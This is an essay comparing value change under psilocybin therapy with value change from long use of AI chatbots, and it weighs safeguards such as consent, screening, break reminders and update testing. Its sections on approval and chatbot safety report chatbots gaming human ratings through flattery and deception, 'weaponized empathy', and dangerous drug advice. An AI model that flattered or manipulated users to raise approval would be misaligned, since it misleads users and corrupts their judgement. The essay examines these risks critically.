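Several philosophers conclude that how a person came to hold a value matters, as well as their present attitude to it. John Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire is autonomous, roughly, if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. He also requires that nothing interfered with their ability to reflect on the process, and that they are not deceiving themselves or reasoning in an obviously inconsistent way. Beth fails this test because she would surely have resisted the brainwashers if she had seen them at work.

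Mele's test is about control. He holds that someone has been compelled to have a value if four conditions all hold. First, the value came about in a way that bypassed the person's capacity to control their own mental life. Second, the bypassing left them practically unable to shed the value. Third, they did not arrange the bypassing themselves. Fourth, they have never had other attitudes that would support the value, apart from any that were also implanted.

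These conditions apply to Beth but probably not to Helen or Martin. Psilocybin may well bypass Helen's control for some hours, but she arranged that by joining the trial and swallowing the capsule. Martin's chatbot influenced him mostly through messages he read and answered, and he had complained about work from the start, so he already had attitudes that supported a change. But the absence of compulsion is a low standard, because people can be treated badly without being compelled.

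Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann, who asks what makes a value change legitimate and applies the question to AI. Ammann judges the process of change and sets aside whether the new value is good. A change is more legitimate the more the person determined it for themselves and the better they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something in jazz and listens for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Finley, who had no opinion of jazz, watches the jazz videos a recommendation system keeps suggesting and is obsessed within weeks. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between.

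Helen did worse than Martin in one respect, because once she had swallowed the capsule she could not stop the process for six hours or more, whereas he could have closed the app at any moment. One reader objected to Ammann that a person may sensibly agree in advance to something that is dangerous to stop halfway, such as crossing a hanging bridge. Helen's session was like this, and she knew roughly how long it would last. Martin's freedom to stop was worth less than it seems, because people redirect a process only if they know it is happening. Ammann offers this standard as a starting point, not a complete theory. It works best for changes that people can see happening.

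### Four tests for Helen and Martin

These arguments suggest four tests. Did the person consent beforehand? Would they approve of the process if someone fully described it to them? Does the new value last when they are away from the influence? Would they have approved of the new value from their earlier point of view?

| Test | Helen | Martin | Facts that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
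| Prior consent | Passes for the drug, perhaps not for a change in values | Passes for the conversations only | What each was told about possible changes in what they cared about |
| Approval of the full process | Probably passes | Unknown | Whether the therapists steered her; how the company trained and adjusted his chatbot |
| Stability away from the influence | Passes | Untested | How Martin feels after some months without it |
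| Approval from the earlier viewpoint | Unknown | Probably passes | What each of them thought before the change |

Helen consented to a drug that might relieve her depression. Whether her consent covered her new priorities depends on what the researchers told her, and according to Paul's argument, any warning could have conveyed only so much. She could at least have accepted the risk of caring about different things, as people do when they decide to have children. Martin chose to open the app and what to talk about. But unless he knew that the system's makers had adjusted it to please its users, he did not choose to be influenced by a system of that kind.

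The second test is close to Christman's. If someone told Helen everything, including how the drug made her more suggestible and how the music and the next day's conversation may have shaped her conclusions, she could reasonably reply that she had expected something like this. She might feel differently if she learned that one therapist disapproved of ambitious women and had let it show. Martin would need to learn how the company trained the chatbot, whether its claims about overwork were true, and how often it had restated his own opinions in better words. He might not mind any of this, or he might feel cheated.

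The original objection applies to this test too, because Helen and Martin would judge the description by their present values. Adrien, the young man at the Peruvian centre, came to attribute his doubts about the treatment to a demon. A full account of how the rituals had influenced him might only have convinced him that the healers knew what they were doing. Such an account is more useful before the person has settled on an interpretation, or when it comes from somebody with no stake in it.

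Helen seems to pass the third test, since she has lived with her new priorities for a year without taking the drug again. Part of the influence may be continuing if she still sees fellow enthusiasts every week, but nothing in her case suggests that she does. Martin has not spent a month away from his chatbot. If he stopped using it and his old priorities returned, this would suggest that the conversations had been sustaining the new ones. It would not prove that the new priorities were bad for him, since many people also exercise less when they lose a running partner. Passing the test also proves little on its own, as Beth's extremely stable new values show.

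The last test avoids judging the change by its own results, and Martin may do better on it than Helen. He began by complaining about his job, and his old messages might show that in the first month he already wished he saw more of his family. If so, the chatbot helped him act on something he already wanted. Before her session, Helen put her career ahead of nearly everything. If she had been shown a film of her life a year later, she might have been appalled to see colleagues overtaking her. But she also sought treatment, so part of her wanted things to change. A questionnaire before the session about her priorities, and which of them she wished were weaker, would have been better evidence of what she wanted than her memory is now.

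Giving the earlier self a veto would often be a mistake. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking when he begins using a therapy chatbot. A system that served only his initial preferences would encourage those ways of thinking and hinder any later change of heart. If Bob had begun as a conspiracy theorist, such a system would try to keep him one. Helen was depressed when she entered her trial, so her earlier point of view may have been partly a symptom. Earlier approval doesn't guarantee later satisfaction either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which an AI helps a man achieve his greatest ambition, to be a poet, but he dislikes being one.

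Carroll and colleagues examine a cautious rule under which an AI may influence a person only if, by all the preferences the person could come to have, the outcome is at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. The rule prevents Bob's conversion, but it also rules out a great deal of help, and where possible selves disagree strongly enough, it permits only inaction. Under it, Helen's therapists would have had to send her home if a single version of Helen would have preferred to remain as she was. The researchers compared eight standards for how an AI should treat changing preferences, and each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

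None of the four tests is therefore decisive, but they are useful together because they fail for different reasons. A manipulator who implanted a stable value could defeat the third test but would have more trouble with the fourth, because the manipulator cannot change the earlier self.

### Approval as a target

Later approval is evidence that a change was good only if people are less likely to approve of bad changes than good ones. Suppose half the changes a chatbot might cause are good for the person, and people later approve of 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Of every 100 changes, people approve of 45 good ones and 15 bad ones, so an approved change has a 75 per cent chance of being good.

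Now suppose that the company keeps adjusting the chatbot to raise approval. Some adjustments lead to better value changes, and others only make people more content with whatever has happened to them. If the whole rise in approval comes from the second kind, people might end up approving of 95 per cent of the good changes and 90 per cent of the bad. Total approval rises from 60 per cent to more than 92 per cent, but an approved change now has only a 51 per cent chance of being good. Approval is no longer independent evidence that a change is good, because the company selected the system for producing approval.

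The numbers are invented, and selecting for approval doesn't always do this much damage. If the company had only two chatbots and kept the more popular one, approval would lose little of its meaning. The danger grows as a system has more ways to try to please people and as its makers reward success more precisely. Helen's psilocybin can't adjust to her reactions. Her therapists can, but they see few patients and answer to people who measure other things, such as symptoms of depression.

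Carroll and colleagues argue that training on human ratings already resembles the standard that counts only Bob's final preferences, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. They interpret flattery and deception by chatbots as ways of getting higher ratings. Training a chatbot on the ratings Martin gives each evening does not automatically corrupt his judgement a year later that his life has improved. But a chatbot that learns to agree with him will tend to make him surer that he was right all along, and he will probably bring that confidence to any later reflection.

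Better evidence would come from measures that nobody used in training. Martin's wife could say whether he is easier to live with, and his father could say whether the visits are a pleasure or a duty. Martin could reconsider the change after some months without the chatbot. If a company rewarded its systems for favorable reports from users' spouses, those reports would gradually lose their value as evidence too.

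### When the AI describes the user's values

Martin may well reflect with the chatbot, by asking it what he really cares about, even though reflection is supposed to be when a person steps back from an influence. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how people react to an AI's answer about what they really care about in a small study, *AI and My Values*.

Over about a month, twenty people spent an average of 3.3 hours chatting with Day, a chatbot instructed to behave like a curious friend. They also answered a standard 57-question survey covering 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. An AI model then read their chats and predicted their answers. About 30 per cent of its value scores matched the person's own exactly, and 64 per cent came within one point on the six-point scale.

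The researchers showed each participant two unlabelled charts, one based on the person's own answers and the other on the AI's predictions. Fifteen chose their own as the better picture of their values, and five chose the AI's. Some of those five choices had ordinary explanations. One participant had misread several survey questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale, and that the AI had given stronger ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that the AI could describe people's values better than they could themselves, but it does show that people's own reports of their values are imperfect.

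Participants' reactions to the AI's reasoning are more troubling. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, while the AI gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read this explanation, he said it was "really true" and that he just didn't think about the subject. The AI had taken his silence for indifference, and its fluent account led him to doubt his own answer. A woman who had rated care for nature highly faced a similar challenge and conceded that she did little about it. The AI may have told her something useful about the difference between holding a value and acting on it.

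A later paper, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), adds that some participants revised their understanding of themselves on the spot, and that several deferred to the machine even while noticing that they were doing so. Both papers warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead or persuade them.

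Neither paper shows that anyone's values changed. The researchers did not repeat the survey afterwards, and a participant who accepts a new description of himself on a video call may soon forget it. The study does show how endorsement could go wrong even if what a person cares about stays the same. If the chatbot convinces Martin that he has always been a family man at heart, he will think his earlier self would have approved of his new priorities. His old messages, read without the chatbot's commentary, would be a better guide to his earlier view.

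### Upbringing, friendship and art

A sceptic could reply that these standards would condemn most of the ways people's values change. Nobody consents to their upbringing. Friends change each other for decades without discussing it, and a novel can alter what a reader cares about by making them cry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists love, religious conversion, university education and art among possible transformative experiences. Helen's devotion to her career may itself have come from parents who praised her only for good marks, and her employer certainly benefited from her long hours. If her old values came from influences she never chose, it seems arbitrary to treat them as authentic and the new ones as suspect.

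The reply is right that earlier values have no special authority just because they came first. But that does not make all influences equally acceptable, since people already distinguish a strict upbringing from indoctrination, and a friend from a flatterer. Consent is a poor way to draw these distinctions, because people often do not consent to the good influences either.

Parents have an excuse for shaping a small child's values, because the child has to get some values from somebody and has little capacity for self-control to bypass. A chatbot lacks this excuse with Martin, who is an adult with values of his own. Children also grow up to meet teachers, friends and lovers who disagree with their parents, and they can use one influence to examine another. People worry most about upbringings that lack these other influences, as in a closed sect. Martin still has his colleagues and family to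 argue with, but he would be worse off if the chatbot had gradually replaced them.

Friends risk something in a friendship. Martin's oldest friend may change as much as he does over the years, and had opinions before Martin asked for them. The friend can also tell Martin that he is behaving badly and accept that they may not speak for a few weeks. A chatbot could be trained to disagree too, but a company that relied on nightly approval would tend to train it not to. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that deferring to someone becomes a problem when it leads to the kinds of distortion they looked for in the Claude records, but is not harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let others decide for them.

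A novel is the same for every reader. It may be sentimental or dishonest, but its next chapter doesn't change according to which sentence moved Martin, and he can compare his reaction with those of other people who have read the same pages. Online feeds that select music or videos based on a listener's past behaviour offer less of this protection, which is one reason Finley's love of jazz seems more doubtful than Daniel's.

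These differences are matters of degree, and a human being's influence could raise the same concerns. If a friend agreed with Martin every evening for a year and was paid according to how much Martin enjoyed the conversations, Martin would have good reason to reconsider what he had come to value that year. After reconsidering, he might still decide to see more of his family.

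## Which safeguards of psychedelic practice could carry over to AI

If a person's approval after a change is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, protection has to come earlier. Psychedelic researchers screen people, warn them, keep sober companions in the room and talk with them afterwards. Each precaution relies on some feature of a psychedelic session, so it will work for AI only if chatbot use has that feature or a substitute for it.

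### Screening

Helen had to answer questions about her psychiatric history before she could join her trial. *Ethics and ego dissolution* (Smith and Sisti, 2020) reports that clinical trials had recorded no psychosis in their participants, and suggests that careful screening may be the reason. A survey of 1,993 people about bad experiences with psilocybin, mostly outside medicine, found three whose accounts fitted a lasting psychosis. But at that rate, a few hundred trial participants would probably have included no cases even without screening.

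Screening requires somebody who controls access and knows who is at risk, but Martin just downloaded an app. Morrin and colleagues list traits and circumstances that might make a user more vulnerable, such as isolation, lack of sleep and drugs that raise dopamine, but they offer these as hypotheses. Some of these also change from month to month, so a check when Martin signed up would soon be out of date.

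Lawmakers have asked companies to screen mainly for age. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, makes companies either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

Even perfect screening would not have settled whether Helen should take a drug that might change her priorities. Doctors can screen for psychosis risk, but they have no questionnaire for identifying people whose values ought to stay as they are. The decision to take the drug was Helen's, so it depended on what the researchers told her.

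### Consent to becoming different

Smith and Sisti propose an "enhanced" consent process that warns patients about changes in personality and values. In their sample wording, the therapist tells patients that they may become more spiritual, whether or not they already are, and that their families may see them as different. The therapist also explains that some of the benefit may come from suggestion, and asks whether any of these changes would be difficult for them. Without this conversation, an atheist might assume that only religious people have religious experiences on psilocybin.

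Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, separates two purposes of consent, giving permission and helping patients choose what suits their values. Enhanced consent can probably achieve the first, but Jacobs uses Paul's argument about transformative experience to conclude that it still can't achieve the second. In one trial, smokers who had tried many times to quit often looked back on quitting as one of the least important results.

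Smith and Sisti point out that people validly consent to marriages and new jobs without being able to imagine them fully. Jacobs replies that a patient is in a weaker position, facing a professional who knows much more and has a duty of care. A chatbot company also knows much more than Martin does, but it treats him as a customer.

Therapists can give patients some figures on value change. Jacobs cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18 per cent of participants, judging for themselves afterwards, said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent said they had changed for the worse. No company could honestly give Martin even figures like these, because the chatbot experiments have not followed people's values over months of use.

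The nearest legal requirement is much narrower than Smith and Sisti's warning. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve US state laws they reviewed require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which Martin already knows. Morrin and colleagues suggest a health notice, closer to Smith and Sisti's warning, that appears when a user picks a risky chatbot personality, such as a very sycophantic one with mystical leanings.

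A warning may not make the chatbot less persuasive. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, it made little difference whether people knew the chatbot was trying to change their minds. But a warning can give someone the chance to decline.

Helen could consent once because she was having one session with one drug. Martin's chatbot changes whenever the company updates it, and his conversations moved from his job to his marriage. Jacobs describes how long-term psychotherapy handles such changes. The therapist discloses more as the work develops, and the patient is free to stop. This is a better model for AI, but Jacobs also cites a warning from writers on psychoanalysis that patients who have become deeply attached to the analyst may no longer be free to decide. A new consent form in October would reach Martin after he had come to trust the chatbot. He would do better to decide in January,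 before it had much influence on him, to take a month off from it in the summer.

### A session with an end

A psilocybin session ends when the drug wears off. Some lawmakers have tried to give chatbot use a similar boundary by requiring reminders. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to send reminders at least every three hours to users the company knows are minors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The reminders must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists five states, including New York and Colorado, where chatbots must remind all users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Washington requires this reminder every hour for minors but does not require a prompt to take a break, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

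If Martin talks to his chatbot for 45 minutes every evening, he will spend more than 270 hours with it in a year without seeing a three-hour reminder. The rule treats each sitting as a separate dose. That makes sense for someone who stays up all night with a chatbot, but Martin's exposure builds up over months. Adam's Law adds time limits, but only for minors, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

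A longer break from AI might do more. Morrin and colleagues say that briefly stopping AI use may weaken a person's conviction in some cases of AI-associated delusion, though in others the delusion persists. Their observation is about false beliefs, and nobody knows whether a break would affect values, so Martin would have to take one to find out.

### A sober companion

Helen's therapists had not taken the drug, so they could judge what was happening by ordinary standards. Smith and Sisti add that working in pairs gives each therapist a witness and someone to consult. A chatbot can't provide an independent check on its own influence, because if Martin asks it whether he has come to rely on it too much, the answer comes from the system he is worried about.

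Another AI system might help. A different model gave more cautious advice to the man who became psychotic after taking psilocybin and other drugs. But a second system trained on similar text and ratings might share the first one's bias, and Martin would have to think of asking it. His wife is more independent, and she can see how he behaves when he isn't using the AI.

Companies can't provide a human companion for everyone. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week and a person spent five minutes reading each one, the reading would take 100 million hours a week, or 2.5 million people working full time. About 21 people could read a random sample of 10,000 each week, but at the rate found in the Claude records, about eight of those conversations would have severe potential for reality distortion. Software can read every conversation, but the company that runs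 the chatbot usually runs that software too.

Adam's Law brings in an outsider in one kind of emergency. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, the company must alert the parents. This may save lives, but it would not help with a gradual change in an adult's priorities, which would not trigger an alert.

### Avoiding imposed meanings

The non-directive support that Carhart-Harris and colleagues recommend is still active and structured. The facilitator can reassure Helen and keep her safe without telling her what her vision of her brother meant, and it is often best to say nothing.

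A chatbot has to write something, and if it tried to be non-directive by repeating Martin's own interpretations, it would be sycophantic. The nearest equivalent to being non-directive is what Morrin and colleagues call calibrated challenge, introducing disagreement or uncertainty while keeping the conversation workable. For example, when Martin says that his job is ruining his marriage, the chatbot could ask what his wife would say was wrong.

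Some evidence supports offering a more challenging chatbot setting. Morrin and colleagues cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which disagreeable chatbots sometimes made people's political attitudes less extreme and tended to make people less certain of them. But participants preferred to keep talking to the sycophantic versions, so many users might turn the challenging setting off. The experiments were also brief and did not measure values.

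A chatbot can also steer people by challenging them. The neutral-sounding chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment did so by raising considerations mainly on one side. A company could test its chatbot with pairs of opposite plans, such as working less and working more, and check whether it questions both equally hard.

Morrin and colleagues also want users to be able to limit what a chatbot remembers between conversations. They cite research suggesting that long histories make a chatbot more likely to adopt the user's point of view. But memory did not make the chatbot more likeable in the month-long British experiment, so a limit might make a chatbot echo Martin's old opinions less without making him any less attached to it. He should save his old messages before setting a limit.

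### Integration and outside checks

Integration has less evidence behind it than its prominence in psychedelic practice implies. When Smith and Sisti wrote their paper, no trial had tested whether the accompanying psychotherapy was necessary for benefit or safety. They recommend the psychotherapy as a precaution because experienced therapists consider it critical. Integration can also do harm if the helper wants to promote a particular interpretation, as Adrien's case at the Peruvian centre suggests.

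Evans proposes borrowing integration and harm reduction from psychedelic practice to help people after intense experiences with AI. Harm reduction makes a risky activity safer without requiring people to stop. Evans does not want to treat people as psychotic just because they hold unusual spiritual beliefs, and notes that some users report feeling less lonely or understanding themselves better, while others feel damaged. Comparing the two groups might show which habits help.

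Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to encourage patients to check new beliefs with outside sources, see other people and sleep properly. Someone who thinks they have discovered a law of physics can show it to a physicist. Martin can't ask an expert whether family matters more than work, but he can check the beliefs that led him to that view. If the chatbot persuaded him that his father felt abandoned, he can ask his father whether that is true.

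Martin's integration would have no session to follow, so somebody would have to choose a date for it. The need for integration is more obvious after a crisis, and clinicians and support groups have already helped people recover from AI-associated delusions. Morrin and colleagues say that best practice is unclear for milder changes.

### Testing updates before release

A regulator can approve psilocybin once because the molecule is the same in every session, but a company can change a chatbot's character within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Morrin and colleagues propose that companies assess significant changes to memory, warmth or sycophancy in advance, publish a short account of what they changed and why, and watch afterward for signs of trouble such as longer sessions and more use at night. They also want an independent body to collect reports of harm from clinicians and users, as Britain's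 Yellow Card scheme does for side effects of medicines. These ideas come from drug regulation rather than psychedelic practice, which has no equivalent of a software update.

AI companies have too many users to supervise, but having so many makes testing easier. A company could give an update to randomly chosen volunteers, keep others on the old version, and ask both groups to rank their values before and some months after. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, it would need about 1,570 people in each group. Detecting a shift of a fiftieth would take about 39,000 in each, more than any psychedelic trial could recruit but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. However, companies would have to wait months for results or release updates to most people before the test had finished.

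Such tests need consent too. In 2012 Facebook altered the emotional tone of 689,003 people's news feeds to see whether this would change the tone of their own posts, and it did. Morrin and colleagues cite this as an example of how a company can make such a change unilaterally. Outside researchers should also have access to the test results, because a company that measures its own influence may be slow to publish unfavorable ones.

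Some of these safeguards are entering the law, mostly to protect children. The June 2026 text of SB 1119, a California bill, required companies to assess and document risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, starting in July 2027. The signed law also requires an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Tobey and colleagues describe proposed rules in Colorado under which the attorney general would consider how well a company had tested and monitored its safeguards for minors, including those against simulated emotional dependence. The Colorado proposal is closer to the concern about Martin, although he is an adult.

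### Chatbots as companions on a drug

Some people now use a chatbot as the sober companion for a psychedelic session. In *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs and Using AI*, Al-Sibai retells MIT Technology Review's account of Peter, who took eight grams of psilocybin mushrooms in 2023. He used ChatGPT for a calming playlist and for reassurance as he came to imagine himself as an all-seeing beast covered in eyes. He considered the experience transformative. Cost is one reason people use a chatbot, since a licensed practitioner in Oregon charges $1,500 to $3,200 a session.

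A chatbot used as a trip sitter is sober, but it can't physically stop someone from walking into traffic. It also tends to follow the user's lead, and the drug makes the user unusually suggestible. Most chatbots are built for conversation, but Will Van Derveer, a psychotherapist quoted in GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips*, says that good psychedelic therapy involves as little talking as possible.

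The evidence of harm consists mostly of individual cases. A review of 2025 in Evans's newsletter, Ecstatic Integration, mentions a couple of cases of "AI psychosis" linked to cannabis, and reports that ChatGPT has told users they were in the Matrix and needed more ketamine to wake up. It also describes a study in which clinicians rated chatbots' advice on drug safety highly overall but found dangerous errors, including wrong emergency helplines. The advice varied with the researchers' phrasing, which is worrying because people on psychedelics may not word their questions carefully. None of this shows how often such sessions go wrong, or whether they change values more than the drug alone.

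The alternative to a chatbot may also be something worse than a trained therapist. The newsletter's author thinks chatbots generally give better advice about difficulties after a trip than most guides in psychedelic culture, but nobody has tested this opinion. A developer of an integration tool quoted in the newsletter wants people to treat the tool as a journaling companion rather than a guide, and requires human review before anything goes into live support. For someone who will take the drug anyway, having a friend in the room and a chatbot for factual questions is probably safer than having only a chatbot or nobody.

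### The objection from paternalism

An adult who uses a chatbot to think about his marriage may reasonably resent a system that warns him, limits him and questions his conclusions. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that some supporters of relational AI find the discussion of "AI psychosis" paternalistic and think it enforces a narrow idea of a normal mind. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* treats psychedelics and "Socratic" AI as voluntary aids to moral self-improvement that let people engage critically with reasons. On that view, Martin may be doing something admirable.

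Lawmakers have avoided part of this problem by writing their strictest rules for children. New York's law of October 2026 bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for users under 18. But protections for children can still affect adults. Under Adam's Law, a company that chooses not to determine every user's age must give adults like Martin the chatbot meant for teenagers.

The strictest psychedelic safeguards are justified because someone like Helen may be unable to make sound decisions for several hours, so her therapists can fairly stop her from driving home. Martin never loses that ability, so nobody is entitled to stop him from writing about his father at midnight. Optional memory limits, a choice of chatbot manner and honest warnings leave the decision with him. Requiring the company to test its updates and publish the results wouldn't restrict him at all, and he would learn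 something about the chatbot that he can't find out by talking to it.
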